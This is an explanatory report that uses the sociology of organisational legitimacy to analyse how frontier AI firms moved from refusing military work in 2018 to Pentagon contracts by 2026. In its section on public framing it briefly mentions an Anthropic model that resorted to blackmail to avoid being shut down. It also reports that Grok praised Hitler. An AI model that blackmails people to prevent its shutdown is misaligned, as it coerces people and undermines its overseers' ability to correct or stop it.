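# How frontier AI firms win acceptance as military and government suppliers

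## What legitimacy means and how new industries acquire it

Frontier AI firms develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. In 2018 the industry mostly kept away from military work, but by 2026 it was supplying the US defence department (the Pentagon) and other parts of government.

To keep selling to the military and government, an AI firm needs the tolerance of many people besides the buyer, because Congress can hold hearings, judges can block decisions, engineers can resign and commercial customers can go elsewhere. Sociologists call the acceptance a firm wants from these audiences legitimacy. The idea belongs to institutional theory, the branch of sociology that studies how organisations come to seem proper and normal. Its researchers have mostly looked at schools, hospitals,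 banks and power plants, but they have worked out in some detail how an unfamiliar trade becomes an ordinary one.

### What the word covers

Most researchers use the definition in Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). An organisation is legitimate when people hold a "generalized perception or assumption" that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions of their society or group. Legitimacy therefore depends on the audience, and a firm can be legitimate to generals but not to its own engineers.

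Suchman later helped to revise the wording. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which reviewed 1,299 publications, dropped "desirable" because it invited confusion with reputation, and defined legitimacy as an organisation's perceived appropriateness to a social system. It also sorted organisations into four states. Nobody is currently judging an "accepted" organisation, while a "proper" one has recently faced scrutiny and passed. The other two states are "debated" and "illegitimate". Acceptance is the safer position. A food company whose customers never think about it is more secure than one that has just passed an inspection. Debate often starts when an organisation moves into a new area, much as a chatbot company does when it takes on military work.

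Legitimacy matters because most people will not deal at all with an organisation they regard as illegitimate. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of gamblers who buy state lottery tickets but would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds.

Legitimacy also differs from reputation, which *Reputation and Status* (2016), an editorial in the Academy of Management Journal, defines as beliefs about an actor's quality. A bookie who always pays promptly may have an excellent reputation among regulars, but the lottery customer will still refuse to bet with him.

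Trust is narrower than legitimacy: it is a willingness to rely on somebody in a particular matter. Legitimacy can lead to trust. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, one of the papers that started the field, Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed that job applicants and government agencies are more willing to trust an organisation's hiring if it follows recognised procedures, such as equal opportunity programmes. But a patient can accept without question that a hospital is legitimate and still not trust the surgeon.

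A legal business can also strike people as disreputable or odd. In 1978 Congress required electric utilities to buy power from independent plants, which until then had almost no way to sell it. Sine, Haveman and Tolbert (2005), in *Risky Business?*, quote a wind-power executive who struggled to recruit in the years around that law because nobody took such companies seriously: "We lacked legitimacy in the eyes of the public."

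Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Meyer and Rowan describe car makers trying to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car. If the car makers dictate those standards, they have captured the regulator. This doesn't guarantee that drivers will find the cars acceptable, and drivers who learn who wrote the standard may think less of both the standard and the cars.

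Moral justification is the hardest to separate from legitimacy, because in ordinary speech people who call something legitimate usually mean that it is right. Perceptions can be wrong in either direction. The founder of an early biogas plant told Sine and colleagues that the permits took four years, partly because neighbours and officials feared an explosion. The plant actually made an explosion less likely, since it captured methane that was already escaping from the landfill. Conversely, Meyer and Rowan remark that a government may pay a large defence contractor for following agreed procedures even when the product does not work. *The Simple Analytics of Organizational Legitimacy* suggests that measurement and audits might close this gap between perceived and real qualities.

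Some theorists reject the perceptual definition altogether. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham denies that legitimacy is only a matter of subjective acquiescence. This objection is strong for governments, whose subjects may acquiesce because they see no alternative. But the perceptual definition is practical for studying firms, because a researcher can find out whether Congress or a workforce accepts something without first deciding whether they should.

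### Four grounds for acceptance

Suchman sorted the reasons people accept an activity into three types. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interests, as when an officer accepts a new supplier because its software saves the unit time. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the activity is right, whether or not the person judging gains from it. Cognitive legitimacy means that people understand the activity and take it for granted, to the point where doing anything else would need explaining. Deephouse and colleagues illustrate this third type with the 1960s saying that nobody ever lost a job by buying IBM.

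The sociologist W. Richard Scott added law as a source of legitimacy. In a table that Scott and Davis reproduce from his earlier work, institutions work through rules, moral obligation or shared understanding, and legal sanction is a separate basis of legitimacy. An activity has regulative legitimacy when it meets laws, official rules or recognised standards. Regulative and moral legitimacy can overlap. Scott counts certification and accreditation as signs of moral obligation, yet a technical standard that a government writes into its purchasing rules works much like a law.

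In *Fools Rush In?*, an article on how new industries form, Aldrich and Fiol (1994) divided legitimacy into two types. Cognitive legitimacy is how far people take the new kind of organisation for granted. Sociopolitical legitimacy is how far the public, opinion leaders and officials see it as conforming to recognised principles or accepted rules. Their cognitive type matches Suchman's, and their sociopolitical type combines the moral and regulative grounds. Pragmatic legitimacy has no obvious place in the scheme, though Alex Bitektine, whose 2011 definition Deephouse and colleagues quote, counts it as part of a sociopolitical evaluation.

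| Ground | Why the audience accepts the activity | Scott's term | Aldrich and Fiol's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | It serves the audience's interests | None | Unclear; sociopolitical for Bitektine |
| Moral | The audience judges it right | Normative | Sociopolitical |
| Regulative | It meets laws, official rules or standards | Regulative | Sociopolitical |
| Cognitive | People understand it and take it for granted | Cultural-cognitive | Cognitive |

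Deephouse and colleagues warn researchers not to separate these grounds for legitimacy too strictly, because one act can serve several of them. For example, early car makers entered public certification contests, which helped to justify the young industry, made it easier to understand, and advertised the winners.

Audiences also look for different things. Deephouse and colleagues cite research on companies accused of using sweatshops, in which investors and the general public reacted differently to the companies' replies. A firm in that position can rarely satisfy everybody. In their view, it does better to work out what each audience cares about and offer reassurances that satisfy enough of them most of the time.

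### What a new industry does to gain acceptance

A new industry starts out with little legitimacy. Its founders must raise money from sceptics and hire untrained people, with few precedents to point to. Aldrich and Fiol proposed strategies for founders at four levels, from the single firm up to public institutions. At each level they offered one proposition about cognitive legitimacy and one about sociopolitical legitimacy. AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Fools rush in?*, lists these propositions in order.

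Within a single firm, founders use symbolic language and behaviour to make the work intelligible, and they keep their story consistent so that people will think it respectable. AcaWiki says the founders are disguising how radical the work is. Bitektine says, more mildly, that they describe the innovation broadly enough to fit a category people already have. This might work because, as Thaler (2026) argues in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, individuals judge an organisation partly by how well it fits its category and do not simply follow signals of what others think. Showing people round can also help, as when the biogas founder hired buses and gave the neighbours tours.

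Firms in a new industry converge on a dominant design, which gives outsiders one design to understand instead of several. The firms also organise so that they can act together. California's independent power producers did much of this through an association. It held annual conferences where experienced entrepreneurs explained what had worked for them, and it pressed the state for standard contracts.

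Relations with other industries are harder, because established companies can refuse to cooperate or can oppose the new industry. Aldrich and Fiol advise promoting the new activity through third parties such as trade associations, and negotiating and compromising with the established companies. Independent power producers had little choice but to negotiate, because the utilities owned the wires and were the only wholesale customers. At first, some utilities refused to connect the new plants.

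To gain acceptance from public institutions, a new industry tries to get its subject into curricula, so that graduates already know it, and it markets itself and lobbies collectively. Meyer and Rowan had noticed something similar inside companies, where new departments such as personnel and advertising tried to become professions, with rules of practice and certificates that schools and laws would enforce.

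Some of these moves show that a newcomer meets the existing standards, and others change the standards. Deephouse and colleagues call the first "gaining" legitimacy and the second "institutionally innovating". An AI company that obtains a security approval is gaining legitimacy, while one that helps write the approval rules is closer to capture, or at least to something its critics can call capture.

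Aldrich and Fiol called their account speculative because nobody had systematically studied failed industries, so they could not tell whether those industries had used the same strategies as the successful ones. They also accepted that legitimacy was one of several influences, along with the state of the economy, latent demand for the product, competition from related industries and the founders' skills. This report later considers those other influences as rival explanations.

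### Copying, display and overacting

Firms that want acceptance tend to end up looking alike. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes how the sociologist Walter Powell used to see colourfully dressed students change into muted business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews. Powell and Paul DiMaggio wanted to know why organisations do the same. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), they explained it by isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to become alike.

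DiMaggio and Powell named three pressures that make organisations resemble one another. Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organisation depends, above all the state. Mimetic pressure arises when managers who do not know what will work copy a peer that seems to be succeeding. Normative pressure comes from the professions, since people with the same training carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike where they depend on concentrated resources, goals are vague, technology is uncertain and professions are strong. A market with one very large buyer and a technology that even its makers cannot fully assess seems to meet the conditions on resources and technology.

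In practice, the three pressures leave much the same traces. If three companies rewrite the same clause of their rules within a few months of each other, the cause could be a customer's demand, imitation, or lawyers who went to the same schools. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by the sequence of events and the record of who asked for what.

Organisations with similar formal structures can work differently. Meyer and Rowan argued that the structures an organisation adopts to satisfy outsiders are often poorly suited to its work, and that organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure without following it in daily work. A No Smoking sign, for example, protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anybody enforces it. Meyer and Rowan also cite econometric analyses, which reassure a company's investors and customers,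 including the Defense Department, even if nobody reads or believes them. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often accept credentials at face value because a real inspection might reveal problems that everyone would then have to deal with.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They argued that people who display good faith also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and they took no position on whether the result is good for society. Later, Deephouse and colleagues cited work suggesting that compliance programmes cut off from practice can lead to misconduct. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that few studies have examined copying and decoupling together, so it is still unclear how often they coincide. A company's published limits on the use of its products therefore show what the company wants an audience to see. Evidence that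 the limits bind has to come from refusals, audits or disputes.

Ashforth and Gibbs (1990), in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, argued that an organisation that works hard at seeming legitimate risks "protesting too much" and leading people to conclude the opposite. They described three kinds of offender: the clumsy actor, who comes across as heavy-handed or insensitive; the nervous actor, who comes across as dogmatic or evasive; and the overacting actor, who makes inflated claims or reacts too strongly to faults. Responding to suspicion with more displays of legitimacy can start a vicious circle, which they thought could leave the organisation with less legitimacy than it had at the start.

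This argument was conceptual and untested, but some later experiments and case studies point the same way. Kimberly Elsbach found in 1994 that accounts that acknowledged failings worked better than denials. In the sweatshop research, very defensive replies slowed a company's recovery with the general public.

### A test in the electricity industry

The independent power industry is a good test of the theory. The 1978 law opened a sector that regional monopolies had kept closed for more than forty years, and founders of new plants could choose between familiar and unfamiliar technology. Sine and colleagues studied what led people to found plants of each kind.

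The researchers collected records of 2,067 facilities founded in California and New York from 1980 to 1992, almost half of the US total for that period. They classed wind, solar, geothermal, biomass and small hydroelectric plants as novel, and plants that burned natural gas, coal and similar fuels as established technology. Most of the established plants were cogenerators, which use surplus heat or steam from industrial processes. The researchers then modeled the time between one founding and the next to estimate how much each change in the surroundings sped up foundings, holding constant the price of gas, interest rates, and each state's population and economic size. One of them also interviewed 52 people from the plants and 20 other participants and observers, including investors and regulators.

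| Change in the surroundings | Rise in foundings, established technology | Rise in foundings, novel technology |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities pay one cent more per kilowatt-hour | 10.7% | 27.3% |
| Federal tax credit for the whole sector | No significant effect | 18.3% |
| Supreme Court upholds the 1978 law | 26.5% | 39.6% |
| More plants of the same kind already operating | 28.5% | 36.4% |
| More neutral or favourable press coverage | 4.7% | 26.4% |
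| A state trade association is active | 89% | 22% |

Almost everything that made the sector safer or more familiar helped the novel plants most. The study's explanation is that a small improvement in the odds matters more to those whose odds were poor to begin with. Trade associations were an exception. They helped all plants, but helped the established technology about four times as much, and the variety of new plants fell by 34% once an association existed.

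The interviews and records suggest why. The Californian association began as a lobby for cogenerators. It recruited all kinds of producer, but serving in its governance took time and money, and in 1987 cogeneration firms held more than half the seats on its board. Over 99% of cogenerators used conventional fuels. Even without a plot against wind power, the association's choice of conference speakers and the emphasis of its reports were enough to shape investors' idea of a sensible plant.

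The 89% figure deserves some caution because the effect of an association is hard to separate from other changes. Sine and colleagues counted each association as active from a year after its founding, which in California means mid-May 1983. The Supreme Court ruled on 16 May 1983, and the model gives that ruling effect six months later. California had about three-quarters of the plants, so the model has to rely heavily on New York, whose association was founded in 1986, to separate the two effects. The presence of an association was also closely correlated (0.95) with the number of conventional plants already running. The researchers used a standard procedure to remove such overlaps, but the effect it assigns to each variable depends on the order in which the variables are entered. The gap between conventional and novel plants is probably more reliable than the size of either number, and it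 fits what the interviewees described.

The study counted new plants, and the researchers inferred legitimacy from people's willingness to build them. They did not measure what anybody thought of the plants, a more basic limit that applies to much of this literature.

### Rival explanations

Utilities bought independent power because the law required it, not because they had come to approve of it. They paid prices based on state rules, after a decade in which oil and gas prices had quadrupled. Need, money and compulsion all mattered alongside legitimacy, and these three can also explain much about AI companies and armed forces without sociology.

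A rival explanation is that the buyer may simply have wanted the product. In that case purchases should track what the models can do, and the firms' speeches, pledges and grants to think tanks made no difference. This explanation is hard to separate from pragmatic legitimacy, which is acceptance out of self-interest, because any sale could be counted as proof of it. Testing for legitimacy therefore requires some sign of acceptance besides the sale, such as a buyer who defends the supplier under attack or keeps it on after a failure. Meyer and Rowan predict that efficiency should decide who succeeds where outsiders can easily evaluate the output, and that success should depend more on conforming to accepted rules and procedures where they cannot.

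Another possible explanation is that the firms needed the money. Training large models is expensive, and governments have large budgets. This would explain why a company changed its mind. If it is right, the timing of the change should depend on the company's costs and financing, with richer firms holding out longer. It does much less to explain why employees, courts or the public would accept the change.

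The last possibility is that the state compelled firms to change their policies. DiMaggio and Powell include coercion among their mechanisms, so institutional theory partly covers this explanation. But a company that signs to avoid exclusion from the market has complied without persuading anyone or being persuaded. If this is what happened, policies should change soon after threats, firms should keep objecting in public or in court, and old restrictions should return when the pressure lifts.

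These explanations can all be partly true at once, which is one reason the evidence is hard to interpret. *The Typical Tools for the Job*, by Schneiberg and Clemens, discusses how researchers can show that the wider context shapes what organisations do, when the obvious alternative is that they are all pursuing their own interests. Meyer and Rowan proposed the cleanest design in 1977. Researchers would give banks loan applications that are identical except that some include econometric projections, and see whether those applicants get more money. Any difference would be due to the ceremony of including projections, since nothing else varies. Nobody can run that experiment on a defence ministry, so researchers have to rely mostly on the order of events: who changed position, when, and what had just happened to them.

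## The move from refusal to contracts, 2018-2026

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help analyse drone footage for Project Maven, the Pentagon's first attempt to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Diane Greene ran Google's cloud business, which was trying to win government customers from Amazon and Microsoft. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) said the software identified objects in low-resolution video and that its overall purpose was to save lives.

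According to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its AI drone contract with the Pentagon, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Six days later Google published a set of AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

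The promise was narrower than people often remember. On the same day, Greene wrote that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare. Its cloud division was also still pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.

Maven continued without Google. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) lists Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the companies that continued the work, and the programme is now permanent. Military leaders credit it with greatly reducing the time they need to find and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. The protest changed who supplied the software, but the Pentagon still got it. The protest had a larger effect inside the industry, because companies competing for engineers had seen that a drone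 contract could turn employees against them.

### How four firms changed their rules

OpenAI moved first, removing the words "military and warfare" on 10 January 2024 from its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. The policy had banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new text told users not to harm themselves or others, and still gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

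OpenAI did not announce the deletion, but a reporter spotted it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who first said the rewrite was meant to make the page clearer, and later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording left room to support military operations that did not involve developing a weapon in the narrow sense. The old ban may not have been very strict. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by the time of the deletion US military personnel already seemed to be using custom ChatGPT bots for paperwork.

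Anthropic left its general policy alone and wrote exceptions into contracts. In *Expanding access to Claude for government* (June 2024), the company said that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or warning of military activity. Its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons stayed in force. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* adds domestic surveillance to these bans and sets out how the company chooses agencies, based on their legal powers, the independent and democratic oversight they answer to, and their willingness to keep talking to Anthropic. Anthropic has published these criteria but not the contracts.

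The exceptions grew in 2025. In June, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for government users who handle classified information, and said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, provided a human stayed involved. These customers had previously used Claude for tasks like analysing cyber threats.

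Meta's Llama models are free to download, under terms that prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses. In November 2024, after reports that the Chinese military had used Llama, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use the models. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners and gave examples of uses, from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* pointed out that Meta had little power to stop anyone who had already downloaded a model. The announcement mostly changed which users Meta was willing to endorse.

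In February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 commitments on weapons and surveillance. It dropped more of its written restrictions than the other three firms did, since OpenAI and Anthropic still banned weapons work and Meta had only made exceptions to its ban.

### What the firms agreed to do in 2025

OpenAI won a Pentagon agreement in June 2025. On 14 July the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, announced matching awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes of "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. All four were other transaction (OT) agreements, a contract form exempt from most procurement regulations.

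The public announcements gave few details. A freedom of information lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. Under these contracts, as described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the firms agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" in areas including warfighting, intelligence and logistics.

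All four firms also promised the Pentagon feedback on its strategy for adopting frontier AI, briefings on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and staff for tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries use AI. In return, the firms could receive military test data, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future AI adoption.

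A new industry usually has to teach people what it does, as Aldrich and Fiol advised, and here the Pentagon was paying the firms to do so. Under the contracts, the firms were also to forecast the risks of future AI models, on the ground that they had a clearer view of what was coming. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessors to make the forecasts. The objection is reasonable, although the papers do not show whether the Pentagon relied on the firms' forecasts alone.

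Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, read the papers as casting doubt on the firms' stated limits. The contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems", while Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they refuse some uses in autonomous weapons. The phrase shows that the firms expected to work close to the limit, but it does not establish that they crossed it, because an autonomous system can be a supply drone or a program that sorts messages.

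Later amendments added more deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions. An OpenAI amendment for classified networks, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on system oversight. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those firms' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

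In two further documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise its models' refusals of military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

### Ceilings and payments

The $800 million that headlines reported for the awards in July 2025 was the most the U.S. Department of Defense could spend if it used every option. The department's contract notices show that it obligated (legally set aside for payment) only $1,999,998 to Google at the time of the award, or 1% of that contract's ceiling. It obligated the same amount to each of OpenAI and Anthropic.

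OpenAI's figure did not grow much either. HigherGov, a database of federal purchases, still listed about $2.0 million obligated in its entry for the agreement, *HQ08832590012*, at the end of March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the potential value by one dollar. The firms may also be receiving money by other routes. US Cyber Command, for example, obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for training on its AI platform, according to HigherGov. Classified spending might not appear in the database.

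The full $200 million would have been only 2% of OpenAI's $10 billion annual revenue, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The sum actually obligated was about 0.02% of revenue. Larger totals usually include other companies. The Bulletin's analysis found more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine firms' defence work, but it included companies that only owned a sizeable stake in an award winner.

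### From prototypes to everyday use

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, approved to handle sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT's role there as document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

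Claude was never added to the portal. Anthropic had insisted on contractual limits that the Pentagon would not accept, and early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from covered systems. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August.

Anthropic's competitors then reached agreements covering classified networks. OpenAI signed in February 2026 and Google in late April, and xAI also reached a deal for Grok. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that seven companies had such agreements: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection AI. Oracle later became the eighth. The agreements allow "lawful operational use".

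The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* concluded that any AI firm that sets limits will lose its place to one that does not. That may be too strong, since OpenAI says its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies obtained similar terms without the text of their agreements, or whether OpenAI's terms would hold up in a dispute.

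### Civilian agencies and foreign governments

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, made its first big AI deals at nominal prices. In August 2025 GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. The offer lasted one year and included a version for sensitive unclassified work and technical help to get agencies started. Google charged $0.47 per agency through 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*.

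At those prices, the firms were paying to acquire users. An agency that has trained its staff on a chatbot and built it into daily routines has a reason to keep it when the offer ends, and by then few people may ask why the agency uses it. In September 2026, as the nominal-price offers expired, GSA announced discounted, usage-based pricing for ChatGPT. It is not yet clear how many agencies will pay.

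Meta has gone furthest in publicly offering a model abroad for national security work. In late 2024 it extended Llama to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which share intelligence with the United States. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Meta said it would consult the US government before adding more countries. Because Llama is free, these offers are permissions more than sales, and the revenue goes to the contractors who build on it.

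Other foreign deals are civilian. The UK government has an agreement with Google to replace decades-old systems, including some in police forces and the health service, and to train public servants. According to Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation*, the agreement bars Google from training its models on government data.

### Why the rules changed when they did

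The four policy changes came within thirteen months. The companies could have been copying one another, giving in to their buyer, or reacting separately to the same events, and the dates help narrow down which.

| Date | Firm | What it did | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Deleted "military and warfare" from its banned uses | Investors |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Wrote contractual exceptions for selected agencies | Investors |
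| November 2024 | Meta | Made an exception for US defence agencies and contractors | Advertising |
| February 2025 | Google | Withdrew its weapons and surveillance pledge | Advertising |

Pressure from the Pentagon does not explain the 2024 changes well. The Pentagon had been courting Silicon Valley since at least 2015, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford to announce a new unit for buying from technology companies. It was also undecided about chatbots for most of this period. It set up Task Force Lima in mid-2023 to study them and approved them, with many precautions, only in December 2024. By then three of the four firms had already changed their rules. Accounts from the time describe the Pentagon as an attractive customer and do not mention threats.

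Imitation fits the sequence better, since each firm could see that the one before had survived. But the firms did not copy one another's method. One deleted words, two made different kinds of exception and one withdrew a pledge. There is also no public record of an executive citing a competitor's change as the reason. The firms may have been copying other companies instead. In *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024), one investor said company leaders were watching the contracts that Palantir and Anduril were winning, and another said a 2022 essay by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made executives think that working with the military was good.

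Hays also lists pressures that all the firms shared. Building and running the models was very expensive, competition with China had intensified, and layoffs across the industry had made employee protest, which had stopped Google in 2018, less likely. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 may have helped later, but it cannot explain the moves by OpenAI and Anthropic, which came months earlier.

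If money was the main reason, richer firms should have held out longer, and the two with large advertising profits did move later than the two that depended on investors. This is only four cases, though, and the order has other possible explanations. Google had made the most public promise and its workforce had already protested successfully, so it had more to lose by reversing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and Amazon, Anthropic's largest, already sold cloud services to the Pentagon and stood to gain from adding a popular model. The sums obligated in 2025 were also too small for military revenue to have paid for much training, so if money drove the change, it was money the firms and their investors expected later.

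A mix of shared costs, a changed political climate and weaker employee resistance seems to best explain the shift in 2024 and early 2025, and imitation may have made each later step easier. The 2026 agreements are much closer to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by coercive pressure. From January the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of the models it bought, and it excluded Anthropic, the one firm that publicly refused. Within about three months, seven companies that had seen this happen agreed to similar wording from the Pentagon, "lawful operational use".

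## The public arguments firms make for military work

Pressure from the Pentagon may explain why seven companies accepted its wording in 2026, but it didn't give them a justification to offer their engineers, their customers or Congress. The firms already had public arguments for those audiences, most of which they had developed between late 2024 and early 2025.

Framing means describing an activity in a way that brings one way of judging it to mind first. Kwak (2020), in *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles*, notes that the same facts can produce conflicting understandings. A company that analyses drone video for the military can describe the work as protecting soldiers, catching up with China or helping to choose targets, and all three descriptions may be accurate.

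The way firms frame AI also leaves some issues out. In *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it*, Goldman (2025) reported hearing a great deal about national survival and beating China during several days at AI events in Washington, but nothing about copyright or the new Anthropic model that had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI executives have talked about safety mainly as preventing catastrophe, which draws attention away from nearer problems such as lost jobs.

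### Five frames

Competition with China is the most familiar argument in Washington. When Meta opened its Llama models to the military in November 2024, Clegg wrote that one open-source standard would probably dominate AI, as Linux had in software, and that China and other competitors were investing heavily to get ahead. This argument also promoted Meta's own product. Fortune (2024) counted 13 uses of "open source" in the post and noted that Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of the term.

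The argument that military work defends democracies covers more enemies and makes a larger claim, and companies use it to seek moral legitimacy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contrasted "democratic AI" with "authoritarian AI" in proposals that, as The Decoder noted, also seemed to favour American firms and OpenAI in particular. Google took up the theme in February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced its new principles. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon's terms, opens with the same theme.

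Deterrence is the idea that military strength prevents wars. OpenAI (2024) used this argument in October, on the day the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security. It may appeal to people who dislike weapons, because it presents military power as a way to avoid using them.

A simpler argument is that soldiers should have the best software because they defend the country. xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) hardly goes beyond that. Five months earlier, xAI (2025) had also mentioned giving back to the country that made the company possible. Neither announcement mentions China or democracy. xAI's claim to offer the best software was awkward at the time, since AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025) reported that Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in some answers after an update a week before the deal.

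A milder version of the argument presents the model as office software. When OpenAI (2025) announced its Pentagon pilot, its examples were health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. These examples make military work look like what OpenAI already does for everybody else, which helps with cognitive legitimacy. The contract papers that emerged later also listed warfighting and intelligence.

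Finally, some firms argue that they make military AI safer by taking part. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) makes this argument in the same paragraph as the arguments about deterrence and the best tools. Anthropic has used restrictions that might have put off a military buyer as a selling point. It said of its July 2025 award that its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work.

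| Frame | Source | Wording | Main ground of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with China | Clegg for Meta, November 2024 | "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere" | Pragmatic |
| Defence of democracies | Google, February 2025 | "democracies should lead in AI development" | Moral |
| Defence of democracies | Amodei for Anthropic, February 2026 | "to defeat our autocratic adversaries" | Moral |
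| Deterrence | OpenAI, October 2024 | "deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict" | Moral |
| Best tools | xAI, December 2025 | "directly to the warfighter" | Pragmatic |
| Safety through participation | OpenAI, February 2026 | "help shape the technical norms" | Moral |

### How the wording changed

In 2018 Google justified its military work as a way to keep people safe, and offered to continue helping the armed forces in areas such as training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It did not mention China or democracy. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) described a company under pressure from its employees, who were probably the most important audience for this argument. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, asked customers to understand and respect the decision not to support weaponised systems.

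By February 2025 Google was describing a global competition for AI leadership. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that Google's values had not changed, but that many organisations now had capable models and Western democratic values had come under threat.

In 2018 Google promised to proceed with risky technology only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and to consider whether what it offered was unique or generally available. Those tests applied to whatever its bans did not cover. In 2025 Google dropped the bans but kept the tests, so it now weighs weapons work much as it weighs anything else that might cause harm.

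OpenAI's examples changed more than its arguments. In October 2024 it wrote about helping DARPA defend networks and reducing paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, and it still banned developing weapons. In its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepted offensive military operations within limits and wrote that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", although they need closer scrutiny. It attributed the change to new capabilities, better safeguards and a different threat environment. Its sentence about deterrence stayed almost the same, except that OpenAI dropped the "even" before "prevent future conflict".

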